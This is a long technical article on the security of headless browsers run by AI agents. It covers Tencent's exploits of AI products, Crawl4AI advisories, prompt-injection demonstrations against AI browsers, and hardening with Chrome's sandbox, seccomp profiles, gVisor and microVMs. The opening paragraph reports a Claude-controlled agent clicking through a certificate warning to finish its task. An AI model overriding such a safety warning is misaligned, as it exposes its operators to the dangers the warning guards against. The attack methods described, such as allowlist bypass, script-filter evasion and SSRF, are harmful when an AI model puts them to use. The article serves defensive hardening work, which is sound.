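Ukani and colleagues also tested whether agents show the warnings meant to keep people away from dangerous pages. Six of the eight showed no warning for a test page on Google's Safe Browsing list, which covers sites that spread malware as well as phishing sites. Browser Use's browser did warn about a site with an untrusted security certificate, but the Claude model controlling it clicked through the warning to finish its task.

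Browsers built into other products also go out of date. For *Shiny Shells, Rusty Cores*, Franken, Claeys and colleagues (2025) had volunteers test the browsers in 53 products, including smart TVs, e-readers and cars. Many of the browsers used outdated engines, and some engines were already obsolete when the product went on sale.

### Tencent's tests of AI products

Li and Wang of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab ran exploits against live AI products. The lab presented the work at Black Hat Europe 2025, a security conference, and described four cases in its February 2026 white paper. In each case the testers got a server-side browser to open a page they controlled, found that it was an old version, and attacked it.

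| Product | How the testers' page got in | Chrome version | Browser sandbox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI search with a list of approved sites | Redirect from an approved site | 120 | Off | Control of the server |
| AI product with a screenshot feature | Shared page on the product's own domain | Older than the product's other browser | On, judging by a blocked file | Code running in the browser; access to cloud metadata |
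| AI product that opens addresses from conversations | Script filter that missed other ways to run JavaScript | 121 | Not stated | Control of the server |
| AI search with a hidden crawler | Crawler that later fetched an address entered by a user | 122 | Off | Control of the server |

The testers bypassed the allowlists of two products by going through approved sites. One product checked the address it was about to open, but an approved search site had redirect links, and the browser followed one to the testers' page. The other, the product with the screenshot feature, trusted its own domain. The testers had its AI reading feature process a page containing malicious code, which then appeared in the answer. They shared the answer as a public link on the product's domain and asked the screenshot feature to open it.

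The product that opens addresses from conversations tried to make pages harmless by deleting their script tags, but HTML has other ways to run JavaScript, and the testers used one of them. Blocking JavaScript properly would have removed much of the risk, but many modern pages don't work without it.

An operator who updates only the browser that the agent visibly uses may leave another one exposed. The search product refused to open the testers' address, but three days later its crawler visited their server anyway. The crawler was part of a background system, hidden from users, that collected pages people had asked about. The product with the screenshot feature used an up-to-date browser for reading pages and an older one for screenshots.

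All three version numbers Li and Wang give are lower than Director's. They don't date the tests, so it isn't clear how far behind the browsers were at the time.

### What the sandbox changed in these tests

In the two products with the browser sandbox off, the testers used a known bug to start an attack that gave them control of the server. For Chrome 120, they needed another bug to get out of the V8 sandbox. For Chrome 121, where it's unknown whether the browser sandbox was on, they needed two such bugs because another Chrome protection blocked their usual way of running native code. These protections made the attacks longer but didn't prevent them.

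On the screenshot service, the testers got native code running but could not open a file under `/proc` that lists a process's own areas of memory, which a process can normally read. They concluded that the browser sandbox was on. That is a reasonable inference, since a sandboxed renderer has an empty root directory, although some other restriction could have blocked the file.

In this case, Li and Wang queried the cloud metadata service through server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to contact an address that the attacker can't reach directly. They don't report taking control of the server, and they don't say which part of the product sent the request or whether they obtained working credentials. A sandboxed browser can still load web addresses, so the sandbox can't be relied on to protect an internal service that answers web requests.

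The comparison supports turning the sandbox on, because the same testers got full control where it was off and apparently not where it was on. But it covers only three products, which differed in other ways. The testers may have stopped once they reached the metadata service, since that already demonstrated a serious problem. They don't mention trying to escape the sandbox, and an old version of Chrome is likely to have known vulnerabilities that allow it.

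Li and Wang report gaining control of the server in the case of the product with the script filter, but they don't say whether the sandbox was on. They mention no sandbox escape, which suggests that the sandbox was off. They don't say which account ran Chrome in any of the four cases, so the tests provide no evidence about how much running as root adds to the risk. "Control of the server" could also mean control of a container on it.

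The tests don't give a rate of vulnerability either, because Li and Wang chose the products, don't name them, and don't say how many they tested without success. They report that the affected products together serve over one billion users and include products from leading technology companies, so the problem isn't confined to small teams. The white paper also introduces SEChrome, the lab's own protection for server-side browsers, so Li and Wang had a reason to choose striking examples.

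### Control through Chrome's launch options

An attacker can sometimes take over a server-side browser without using a bug in the browser. Crawl4AI is an open-source crawler that collects web pages for language models. Its Docker version includes a server that accepts crawling jobs over the network, and before version 0.9.0 a job could include extra launch options for Chromium. According to GitLab's *GHSA-r253-r9jw-qg44* (2026), an advisory published on 18 June, an attacker could use some of these options to replace the command that Chromium uses to start its child processes, and Chromium would run the attacker's command as the container's user. The server required no login by default, so a single request was enough. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.

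The mistake was to let strangers choose Chromium's launch options, which Chromium then followed. Turning on the browser sandbox would not have fixed this, because anyone who can choose the launch options can also add `--no-sandbox`. The account that runs Chromium matters more, because the attacker's command starts with that account's permissions. *PT-2026-53187 · Pypi · Crawl4Ai* (Positive Technologies, 2026) lists application data, mounted secrets, environment variables and tokens among the things an attacker could read and change.

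After an earlier flaw, Crawl4AI's developers had made version 0.8.9 reject a list of Chrome launch options related to proxies and domain names, but the list missed the ones that run commands. Chrome has over a thousand launch options, according to the cloud security company Wiz, so such a list is hard to complete. Version 0.9.0 instead rejects any outside request that sets extra options, though developers who call Crawl4AI from their own code can still set them.

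To use this flaw, an attacker has to reach Crawl4AI's server, which a malicious page can't normally do just because the crawler opens it. Another flaw fixed in the same version may have been usable from a page. OSV's *CVE-2026-57571* (2026) reports that Crawl4AI saved downloaded files under names that an attacker could influence, so a file could end up outside the downloads folder. If the site offering the download could supply the name, it could have written files to other folders without a browser exploit. The account's file permissions would then have been the main limit on the damage.

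Similar mistakes, which updating Chromium does not fix, have also appeared in other software around agents' browsers. Earlier in 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-26216* (2026) recorded that Crawl4AI's server would run Python code sent in a request, again without a login. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025), a security review that covered Browser Use's source code, reported a critical flaw in the project's only security mechanism.

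### Attacks outside research

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a criminal or a spy using a malicious page to exploit an AI agent's browser. Security researchers carried out the known break-ins of this kind, including the one at PostHog. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-53753* (2026) listed no known attacks, as of 5 November 2026, using a critical Crawl4AI flaw that has public exploit code.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Li and Wang point out that browsers don't produce structured security logs, which makes it hard for operations teams to notice an attack. Many agents also run in temporary containers, and deleting a container can erase traces of an attack. A company that found a break-in might not publish the details or know that a web page caused it.

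Public demonstrations against AI browsers on desktop computers have mostly used prompt injection. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity showed that a malicious calendar invitation could take over a PC through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026). Perplexity has since fixed the flaw. Another invitation made Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, open a malicious website that ran malware in the background.

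The closest confirmed attacks were on Selenium Grid, a system that runs browser tests on many machines at once. Like Crawl4AI's server, it requires no login by default and lets whoever submits a job choose Chrome's launch options. In the campaign that Wiz named SeleniumGreed, attackers replaced the path to Chrome with the path to Python, so the server ran their script instead of a browser. The script gave them a command line, which they used to install a cryptocurrency miner. The account that ran Selenium could use `sudo` without a password, so they had root almost immediately. They then changed the settings to require one, which Wiz believes was meant to keep rival miners out.

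Wiz found more than 30,000 Selenium Grid servers exposed to the internet. About half ran the older versions that the attackers were exploiting, and Wiz confirmed that newer versions could be attacked too. Darktrace's *From Automation to Exploitation* (December 2024) reported two more campaigns, which mined cryptocurrency and sold victims' internet bandwidth. None of these attacks involved an AI agent or a bug in Chrome. Criminals who only want computing power have little reason to pay for a browser exploit while so many servers accept commands from anyone.

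## Running Chrome as an unprivileged user with its sandbox on

The operator of the example deployment can't prevent the next Chrome zero-day, but with Chrome's sandbox on, an attacker would also need a sandbox escape. To turn the sandbox on, the operator has to run Chrome under an account other than root and configure Docker to let Chrome create user namespaces. This takes a new account in the container, one changed line in the agent's code and one extra file for Docker.

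### Repairing the example deployment

The repair starts with the Dockerfile, the list of instructions from which Docker builds the container's image.

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12-bookworm
ARG PLAYWRIGHT_VERSION
ENV PLAYWRIGHT_BROWSERS_PATH=/opt/browsers
RUN pip install playwright==$PLAYWRIGHT_VERSION && playwright install --with-deps chromium
RUN useradd --create-home --uid 10001 agent
COPY agent.py /app/agent.py
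USER agent
CMD ["python", "/app/agent.py"]
```

- `FROM` starts from a Debian Linux image with Python, the same one that Playwright uses in its instructions for building an image.
- `ARG` lets the operator choose the Playwright version at build time. Playwright downloads the Chromium build that matches its own version, so raising this number is how Chromium gets its security fixes.
- `ENV` puts the browser in a shared folder. Playwright would otherwise store it in root's home folder, which the new account can't open.
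- The first `RUN` line installs Playwright, Chromium and the system libraries that Chromium needs.
- `useradd` creates an unprivileged account called `agent` with user ID 10001.
- `COPY` adds the agent's program. Root still owns the file, so the new account can run it but not alter it.
- `USER` switches to the new account for everything that follows, including the running container. This is the line that was missing from the crawler in Rani's study.
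- `CMD` starts the agent.

The second change is in the agent's code, where it launches the browser:

```python
browser = p.chromium.launch(chromium_sandbox=True, env={})
```

Playwright adds `--no-sandbox` itself unless `chromium_sandbox` is true, so deleting the flag from the developer's own list of options isn't enough. The empty `env` keeps the API key out of Chromium's environment variables.

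The extra file is a seccomp profile. The one that Playwright recommends for crawling is a copy of Docker's default with one more rule, which allows `clone`, `setns` and `unshare` without conditions. If the operator saves it as `chrome-seccomp.json`, this command starts the container:

```bash
docker run --rm --init \
  --cap-drop=ALL --cap-add=SYS_CHROOT \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --security-opt seccomp=chrome-seccomp.json \
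  --shm-size=2g \
  --env-file agent.env \
  -v "$PWD/project:/work" \
  research-agent
```

- `--rm` deletes the container when it stops, and `--init` adds a small first process that cleans up after finished ones.
- `--cap-drop=ALL` removes the 14 capabilities that Docker would leave. `SYS_CHROOT` has to go back on the list because Docker's profile permits the `chroot` call, which Chrome uses to empty a renderer's file tree, only in containers that have this capability. The `agent` account can't use the capability itself.
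- `no-new-privileges` stops setuid programs from giving a process extra powers, which closes the way back to root's capabilities that Project Atomic found.
- `seccomp=` replaces Docker's default filter with the modified copy.
- `--shm-size=2g` enlarges the memory that Chromium's processes share. Playwright suggests `--ipc=host`, which also prevents crashes but does it by sharing the host's own memory area with the container.
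- `--env-file` passes the API key to the agent program.
- `-v` mounts the project folder. On the host, user 10001 needs permission to write to it.

Chromium now passes its check for root, creates a user namespace and sets up both layers of its sandbox, as it would on a desktop. An attacker who takes over a renderer can no longer open the project folder or connect to other machines directly. An attacker who also has a sandbox escape gets the powers of the `agent` account. They can still open the folder, and they can read the key from the agent program's environment because that program runs under the same account.

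### Five ways to permit namespaces

The custom profile is only one way to get Chrome's sandbox working in Docker. In *Dockerizing Chrome Security Questions*, a Docker forum user still got an "Operation not permitted" error after switching to an unprivileged account, and listed the workarounds. The user rejected Docker's privileged mode and `SYS_ADMIN`, and suspected that removing the seccomp filter was also too loose.

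| Method | What it opens | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Custom seccomp profile | `clone`, `setns` and `unshare`, for every program in the container | Most Docker deployments |
| `--cap-add=SYS_ADMIN` | The same calls, others such as `mount` and `bpf`, and a near-root power for any process that becomes root in the container | Local development |
| `seccomp=unconfined` | Every system call, though missing capabilities still limit some | A short test of whether Docker's filter is the cause |
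| Setuid helper | No new calls for ordinary programs, but a program that runs as root; in Docker it also needs `SYS_ADMIN` | Chrome installed directly on a server that restricts user namespaces |
| Rootless container | User namespaces on the host, for the account that runs Docker | An addition to the custom profile |

The custom profile permits less than the other options that work in an ordinary Docker container, but the operator has to maintain it. A copy of Docker's profile doesn't change when Docker tightens the original. For example, Docker recently blocked the kernel's cryptography sockets in response to Copy Fail, and older copies lack that block. The safest procedure is to take Docker's current default, add the one rule, and repeat this with each Docker upgrade.

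Removing the filter allows much more than Chrome needs. Docker blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because attackers could use its bugs to break out of containers. Google (2023) reported that 60% of a year's submissions to its reward programme for Linux kernel exploits used io_uring, including every submission that got past Google's experimental protections. Setting `seccomp=unconfined` unblocks both io_uring and the cryptography sockets, though Chrome uses neither to build its sandbox.

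Chromium's page on Ubuntu's user namespace restrictions calls the setuid helper the safest option for developers who run their own Chromium builds, because it leaves those restrictions in place. It also warns that this older sandbox may be slightly weaker. Inside Docker, the helper needs `SYS_ADMIN` to create its namespaces, which removes its advantage, and `no-new-privileges` disables the helper completely.

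In a rootless container, Docker runs under an ordinary account, so root in the container has no administrative power over the host. That limits the damage if an attacker becomes root, but Chrome still won't start because Docker's filter blocks the namespace calls. Chrome will probably also refuse to run as the container's root, because Cernekee's exception may not apply to it.

Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on many machines, has a similar setting, `hostUsers: false`, which gives a group of containers its own user namespace. *Always run Chrome/Chromium with the sandbox*, a guide for Puppeteer users, recommends this setting on clusters that support it. The guide also advises inspecting the running containers afterwards, because managed clusters don't always keep the operator's settings.

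### The disagreement over SYS_ADMIN

Li and Wang accept `--cap-add SYS_ADMIN` as a proper fix, alongside a seccomp profile. They reason that sandbox escapes are scarce and expensive, so keeping Chrome's sandbox is worth a lot even if the container is less restricted. Their own tool, SEChrome, also needs `SYS_ADMIN` in its faster mode, which filters the browser's system calls in the kernel and slowed three browser benchmarks by less than 2%. Another mode works without `SYS_ADMIN`, but with a slowdown of 11% to 33%.

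Others object to granting `SYS_ADMIN` to keep the sandbox on. The Puppeteer guide calls the capability too broad and prefers to fix the seccomp profile. The project description of *docker puppeteer* treats `SYS_ADMIN` as at least as suspect as `--no-sandbox`, and points out that Puppeteer's official documentation seems to discourage the flag while recommending the capability. Playwright suggests `SYS_ADMIN` only for odd launch errors during local development.

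The danger of adding `SYS_ADMIN` depends on which processes can use it. The browser runs as an unprivileged user, so its processes can't use the capability without first becoming root in the container, which `no-new-privileges` prevents. But adding the capability also loosens Docker's seccomp filter for every process in the container, including unprivileged ones. Adding it is less dangerous in a container with its own user namespace, because `SYS_ADMIN` has no effect outside that namespace, but the looser filter still exposes more of the kernel.

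Li and Wang are right that `SYS_ADMIN` with an unprivileged user is better than `--no-sandbox`. It is still worse than the custom profile, which makes the same sandbox work by allowing three extra system calls. `SYS_ADMIN` is therefore useful only on platforms that grant the capability but don't accept custom profiles. Some platforms refuse both, and Li and Wang mention that managed services such as AWS Fargate may restrict the capability.

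### What user namespaces expose

Allowing user namespaces adds risk even with the custom profile, because programs in the container can then reach kernel code that Docker's default profile blocks.

Attackers have often used this route. Loutfi (2023) wrote in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* that 44% of the exploits in a Google report needed unprivileged user namespaces. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Loutfi works for Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and the text of the Google post linked in the article doesn't contain it.

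Fragnesia, a kernel bug from May 2026, is a clearer example. Kernel developers accidentally introduced it on 5 May while fixing part of Dirty Frag, a flaw that let any local user become root, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). Hyunwoo Kim explained, in an analysis that Solar Designer (2026) posted in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, that an attacker needs permission to create user namespaces to exploit Fragnesia, unless they combine it with another bug. Docker's default filter withholds that permission, and Playwright's profile grants it.

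*ExploitGym* tested AI agents against restrictions like these. It reran the tasks in which their kernel exploits had worked, this time loading the kernel at a random address and withdrawing user namespaces. GPT-5.5's successes fell from 22 to 8 and Claude Mythos Preview's from 12 to 3. Together the two defences stopped about two-thirds of the exploits, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that came from restricting namespaces.

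Restricting user namespaces doesn't stop every kernel exploit, either. Copy Fail, for example, worked without them. Security researchers at Qualys also found three ways around Ubuntu's restriction, one through a common command-line program that Ubuntu exempts. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* responds that the restriction was only meant to reduce the exposed kernel code, and that most Linux distributions have no such limit by default.

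Playwright's extra rule allows user namespaces in the browser's container. This doesn't help an attacker who controls a sandboxed renderer until they escape the sandbox, because Chrome's own filter blocks the renderer from creating new namespaces. By contrast, under the default profile with `--no-sandbox`, the attacker can immediately make every system call that Docker's filter allows. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, gives some support for allowing user namespaces and keeping the sandbox on. It concludes that capabilities, seccomp filters and access-control rules prevent privilege escalation better than container isolation does.

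Allowing namespaces is the better choice for a container that mainly opens web pages. If a container runs commands written by a model or code from strangers, Docker's default is better, because an attacker there starts outside any browser sandbox and could use the namespaces immediately. An operator with both kinds of work can put them in separate containers and allow namespaces only in the browser's container.

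When Chromium runs directly on an Ubuntu server, turning off Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces lets every program on the machine create them. A profile for the browser's path exempts only that browser, but according to Chromium's documentation, anyone who can create a program called `chrome` in a folder the profile covers gets the same exemption. The browser's folder should therefore belong to root.

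### Checking that the sandbox is on

Besides `chrome://sandbox`, which covers renderers, Chromium's documentation directs people to `chrome://gpu` for the GPU process. An agent's browser has no screen, though, and the slimmed-down build that Playwright uses for invisible browsing may lack these pages. The kernel's own records are easier to use on a server. With a web page open in the browser, an operator can run this in a shell inside the container:

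```bash
for p in $(pgrep -f -- --type=renderer); do
  grep -E '^(Uid|NSpid|Seccomp)' /proc/$p/status
done
```

`Uid` shows the process's owner, which should be 10001, not 0. `NSpid` lists the renderer's process ID in each PID namespace it belongs to. If it lists more than one ID, layer 1 is working, since an unsandboxed renderer has only one.

A `Seccomp` value of 2 means that the process has a filter, but Docker gives every process in the container a filter, so the value is 2 even under `--no-sandbox`. Newer kernels also report `Seccomp_filters`, the number of filters, which should be higher for a renderer than for the main browser process because Chrome adds its own filter to Docker's. The Puppeteer guide also suggests checking for `NoNewPrivs`, but the run command above sets that for the whole container, so it can't be used there to confirm that Chrome's sandbox is on.

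Without the `--no-sandbox` flag, Chrome exits if it can't build layer 1 of its sandbox, so a successful launch is good evidence that the sandbox is on. The operator also needs to check the browser's full command line for the flag, for example with `ps`. The Puppeteer guide recommends two tests. The first loads a blank page to show that the container can support the sandbox, and the second launches the browser exactly as the application does, since the application may pass flags that the first test doesn't.

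Tools that turn the sandbox off in containers, such as Browser Use, can undo this fix without warning. In Browser Use, the developer has to set the `chromium_sandbox` option explicitly to keep the sandbox on. Chrome also can't start with its sandbox on if the `--no-zygote` option is set, so a developer who leaves that option in may conclude that the sandbox is broken. The Puppeteer guide says that AI coding assistants can write launch code that includes `--no-sandbox`. Checking the running processes in the deployment tests would catch all of these problems, including any introduced by an update.

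### Separating the agent from the browser

With the sandbox on, the main weakness of the repaired deployment is that the agent and Chromium share an account. Two accounts in one container would fix this, but a process would have to start as root to switch to them, which brings back some of the privileges that the run command removed. Using two containers is simpler. The browser's container has the custom seccomp profile and no key or project folder. The agent's container keeps Docker's default profile, the key and the folder, and has no browser.

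Playwright's Docker page shows a command that runs a browser server in a container as the unprivileged user `pwuser`. Programs elsewhere connect to it over the network. The command leaves out the seccomp profile and the browser sandbox setting, so an operator running an agent has to add both and check that the renderers are sandboxed. It also publishes port 3000 on the host, by default on all network interfaces, and the sample client connects without a password. The agent's container and the browser's container can instead join a private Docker network, so the operator doesn't need to publish the port.

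Files can move between the browser's environment and the operator's without a shared folder. Agent Sandbox's *Playwright Sandbox Example* runs a scraping script and Chromium in an isolated container under an unprivileged user, and the operator copies the screenshot out with a Kubernetes command. An attacker who takes over that browser can falsify the screenshot but can't alter anything in the operator's folders.

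### Why the remote-debugging interface must stay private

Many agent tools connect to the browser through Chrome's remote-debugging interface, the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets another program open pages, click, read page contents and run JavaScript. When Chrome launches with a debugging port, any program that can reach the port can use the interface without a password. When Playwright launches Chromium itself, it normally uses a private pipe instead, but an agent in another container needs a network connection.

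Anyone who can reach Chrome's remote debugging port doesn't need a browser exploit to read the cookies of every site the agent is logged in to, or to make the browser open a `file://` address. The sandbox doesn't block the `file://` request because the command comes through the browser process. Criminals have used similarly exposed Selenium servers to mine cryptocurrency.

Attackers already use the debugging interface to steal cookies on desktops. In *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025), Google reported that these attacks increased after it made Chrome's stored cookies harder to steal. Since Chrome 136, according to SpecterOps' *Return of the Cookie Monster* (2026), the debugging port works only with a separate profile folder, so an attacker can't use it to open a person's everyday profile. This doesn't protect an agent, because the agent logs in to its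 accounts in that separate profile.

Accepting only local connections doesn't always keep web pages out, because they run on the same machine. Mondoo's *GHSA-mr32-vwc2-5j6h* describes a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.2.1. A companion to its browser extension forwarded debugging commands and accepted only local connections, but required no token. A website open in the browser could therefore connect to it, read cookies from other tabs and run JavaScript in them. Chrome's own debugging port rejects such connections from web pages unless the operator permits them with `--remote-allow-origins`, and setting that option to `*` removes the protection.

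Only the agent's container should be able to reach the port. Other programs in that container can reach it too, including any command the agent runs through a shell tool.

### Confining the agent's own commands

Running the agent and the browser in separate containers protects the agent's key from the browser, but not from commands the model runs because of injected text. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that restricts each such command separately, without root.

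Sandlock relies mainly on two kernel features. Landlock lets an unprivileged process give up access to files and network ports, and a seccomp filter blocks other dangerous system calls. The kernel enforces rules known before the command starts, such as which folders it may read. A supervising process handles cases that depend on what the command does, such as which address it tries to contact. It can also hold back a command's changes to files until the agent accepts them.

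In the example deployment, the agent could run a text-processing command with access to the project folder but no network, and a separate download command that can't read the folder. An injected instruction that took over either command couldn't send the company's notes to an attacker, as long as the agent didn't pass the notes to the download command. The agent also has to leave the API key out of both commands' environment variables, because file rules don't cover a copy that a command already has.

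Sandlock is fast enough to use for every command. Wang and Zheng found that it added about 5 milliseconds to start-up time, and that starting the same small program took about 44 times as long through Docker. Sandlock runs only on Linux 6.12 or later, which excludes the 6.8 kernel that Ubuntu 24.04 first shipped with. All ten of their tests of the restrictions passed, but the tests checked that the rules worked as written, not whether a skilled attacker could get around them. They ran the tests on a workstation, so an operator who wants to use it inside a container has to check that Docker's filter allows the system calls Sandlock makes.

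Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from what Sandlock protects against. For hostile code from many users, they recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

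## Containers, gVisor and virtual machines as the outer boundary

The repaired deployment runs Chrome's sandbox under an unprivileged user, but its container still shares the host's kernel. An attacker with a sandbox escape and a usable kernel bug could therefore take over the whole server. The operator can make that harder by strengthening the outer boundary, which surrounds the entire browser. The main options for this boundary are a container, a container running under gVisor (which handles most of the container's system calls itself), and a virtual machine with its own kernel.

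### What an attacker has to break

In an ordinary container, the kernel that handles the attacker's system calls also enforces the namespaces, capability limits and seccomp filter, so one kernel bug can undo all three. Docker's default filter leaves much of the kernel within reach. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five products that run code for AI agents, reports that the filter in version 29.5.2 allowed 361 system calls unconditionally. Containers start quickly and run at nearly full speed because they share the host's kernel instead of starting their own.

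gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts another program in between. This program, the Sentry, does the work of a kernel but runs as an ordinary process. When Chrome asks to open a file, the Sentry handles the request and returns the result. It needs the host's kernel for some of this work, but it runs behind a strict filter, which allowed 84 system calls in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test. An attacker who controls Chrome needs a bug in the Sentry and then usually another in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach.

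gVisor's main cost is speed. By Anthropic's estimates, pure computation runs about as fast as before and simple system calls take about twice as long. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Some kernel features are missing, including io_uring. Chrome does work, though. In Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a post on the gVisor project's blog, an agent opens websites in Chrome under gVisor and takes screenshots. They did have to give some containers fixed network addresses, because Docker Compose's usual way of looking up container names doesn't work with gVisor. A research agent spends much of its time waiting for pages, so it should suffer less than a program that handles many small files, but Anthropic's figures aren't for browsers and an operator would have to time their own.

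In a virtual machine, Chrome's system calls go to the guest's kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features keep the guest out of the host's memory. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies the guest with a virtual disk and network card. To reach the host, the attacker needs a bug in the monitor or in the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Normally only the guest's kernel communicates with the virtual devices, so an attacker without root usually has to break that kernel too. If Chrome runs as root in the guest, the attacker may be able to skip that step.

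Full virtual machines can be slow to start and use a lot of memory. MicroVMs start faster and use less memory because they leave out most of the virtual hardware. Amazon's Firecracker boots one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, according to Anthropic. The memory figure excludes what the guest's kernel and Chrome use, which will be far larger. Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines, so operators can keep their usual container tools. Both need hardware virtualisation, which many rented servers don't offer because they are virtual machines themselves.

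| Outer boundary | Between Chrome and the host | What has to break after Chrome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Rules enforced by the host's own kernel | One reachable bug in the host's kernel, or none if a setting undoes the container | Very little speed or memory |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then a strict filter on the host's kernel | The Sentry, then usually the host's kernel | Slower system calls and file access; some missing features |
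| MicroVM | A guest kernel, hardware virtualisation and the monitor | The monitor or the host's virtualisation code, usually after the guest's kernel | A boot for each machine, memory for a second kernel, hardware support |

Anthropic rates gVisor and virtual machines as equally strong when they are configured correctly, and warns that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure. Their security depends on the virtual machine monitor and its virtual devices, which also have bugs.

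### Settings that undo a container

An attacker can sometimes escape a container without exploiting a bug. Docker's privileged mode gives root in the container every capability, removes the seccomp and AppArmor restrictions and exposes the host's devices. Root can then mount the host's disk and change anything on it. Privileged mode also lifts the filter that stops Chrome's sandbox from starting, so a developer may turn it on to fix the browser and thereby remove the container's protection.

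Dropping root in a privileged container helps, because an unprivileged user can't use the extra capabilities directly. But privileged mode is still unsafe, because the attacker can send the kernel any system call and could regain root through a setuid program if the image has a suitable one.

A mounted Docker socket is just as dangerous. Programs send commands to the Docker service through this file, and the service can mount any host folder in a new container. An unprivileged account is safe only if it cannot open the socket, but an agent that starts containers as part of its work needs to open it.

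gVisor and virtual machines don't fix this, because the command goes to the Docker service on the host, outside the boundary. Perot and Chen avoid the problem by running a second Docker service inside gVisor and giving their agent the socket for that one. Containers that the agent starts then also run inside gVisor.

### The runc flaws of November 2025

Even a carefully configured Docker container depends on runc, the program that starts it. While runc prepares the container's files and launches its first program, it has far more power over the host than the container will have.

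In November 2025, runc's maintainers fixed three flaws that allowed a complete escape from the container. According to *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), all three let an attacker write to files under `/proc` that control the host's kernel. runc normally hides these files or makes them read-only. An attacker who can replace certain files in the container during start-up can trick runc into making a protected file writable or writing to the wrong file. The attacker can then change one kernel setting to get the host to run a program with full privileges.

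A malicious web page can't normally use these flaws. The attacks work while a container is starting and need custom mount settings, whereas a page takes over a browser in a container that is already running. Sarai writes that people who don't run container images from unknown sources aren't exposed. But the instructions for building an image can also set up the attack, so an agent that builds images from downloaded projects could trigger it.

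Running the container as an unprivileged user protects against two of the three flaws, CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565, provided setuid programs can't restore root. This works because ordinary file permissions let only root write to the kernel settings. Mapping the container's root to an ordinary user on the host works for the same reason.

The third flaw, CVE-2025-52881, makes runc perform the dangerous write with its own privileges. Sarai doesn't list an unprivileged user as a defence against this flaw. Running the container software without root blocks most of the attack. Neither AppArmor nor SELinux, a similar Linux feature, can stop the full attack.

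Updating runc fixes all three flaws, but whether an update includes the fixes depends on where the operator got runc. Docker has included them since Engine 29.0.0. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in May 2026 that Ubuntu had decided the changes were too extensive to add to the separate runc package in version 24.04. An operator who relied on Ubuntu's updates to that package would still have had the flaws.

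### What Copy Fail did to containers

Copy Fail, the kernel bug that let any user alter the in-memory copy of a file, is a greater danger to browsers. Docker (2026) confirmed that an attacker in a running default container could exploit it without special privileges.

All containers on a host share Linux's page cache, which holds copies of files in memory. Two containers built from the same image often use the same copy of a program. If an attacker in the browser's container altered that copy, the other container would run the altered version, and so might the host if it used the same file. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, adds that the file on disk stays the same. A check of the disk would therefore miss the change.

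Researchers published the bug with a working 732-byte exploit before many Linux distributions had a fix. Docker needed two attempts to block the kernel's cryptography sockets, which the exploit uses. The first, in Engine 29.4.2, also blocked an older call for creating sockets, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Engine 29.4.3 allowed the older call again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, which can recognise a cryptography socket however a program creates it. On hosts with neither system, programs could still create cryptography sockets through the older call. On 27 May, Docker reported that Ubuntu still had no kernel fix.

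The AppArmor rule also helps the repaired deployment, because replacing Docker's seccomp profile leaves its AppArmor profile in place. On an Ubuntu or Debian host with Engine 29.4.3, the rule would still block the exploit if the operator's seccomp profile were out of date.

A virtual machine limits this kind of bug much better. CERT/CC explains that an attacker can't use the bug in a guest's kernel to reach the host directly, because the guest and the host don't share memory in this way. E2B, which sells microVMs for agents, wrote the day after the disclosure that its product's design protects against the bug (Srnka, 2026, *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*). CERT/CC's explanation supports this claim as far as the host is concerned.

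gVisor also avoids many kernel bugs, since most system calls never reach the code that contains them. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* report that Fragnesia, the bug from May 2026, affected some clusters on Google's hosted Kubernetes service but none that used GKE Sandbox, its gVisor option. Google Cloud uses the same bulletin to warn that containers "do not provide a robust security boundary". Another kernel bug, CVE-2026-23111, didn't affect one type of Google cluster in its default configuration, but Google Cloud warns that it might if the operator had turned off the seccomp filter.

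gVisor's protection begins only once it is running. Google Cloud described several flaws in containerd, the service that manages containers on a machine, and pointed out that containerd does some of its work on the host before it starts gVisor. One flaw let an attacker read the host's files through a container's log. Like the runc flaws, these concern how containers start or resume, so a web page would rarely be able to use them.

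| Failure | Usable from a compromised browser? | Does running as an unprivileged user prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Yes | Partly; the user can't use root's powers but can attack more of the kernel |
| Mounted Docker socket | Yes | Only if the user can't open the socket |
| runc, CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565 | Not normally | Yes, if setuid programs can't restore root |
| runc, CVE-2025-52881 | Not normally | No; running the container software without root blocks most of it |
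| Copy Fail | Yes, with the browser sandbox off or after an escape | No |

### A comparison of five agent sandboxes

Companies now offer ready-made sandboxes for AI agents, whose safety depends on more than the type of boundary. Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five such products on one server in May 2026 and used each with its default settings. They assumed an operator running hostile code on their own machines, so the study doesn't cover attacks between customers of a shared service.

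The researchers compared six properties of the products or the isolation software underneath. They measured how much of the kernel hostile code could reach, what that code could learn about the host, and whether an operator could add further protections. They used public records to compare past vulnerabilities, the speed of updates and the amount of automated bug-hunting. To measure kernel access, they tested whether a program in the sandbox could use each of 14 features that past exploits had relied on, such as io_uring.

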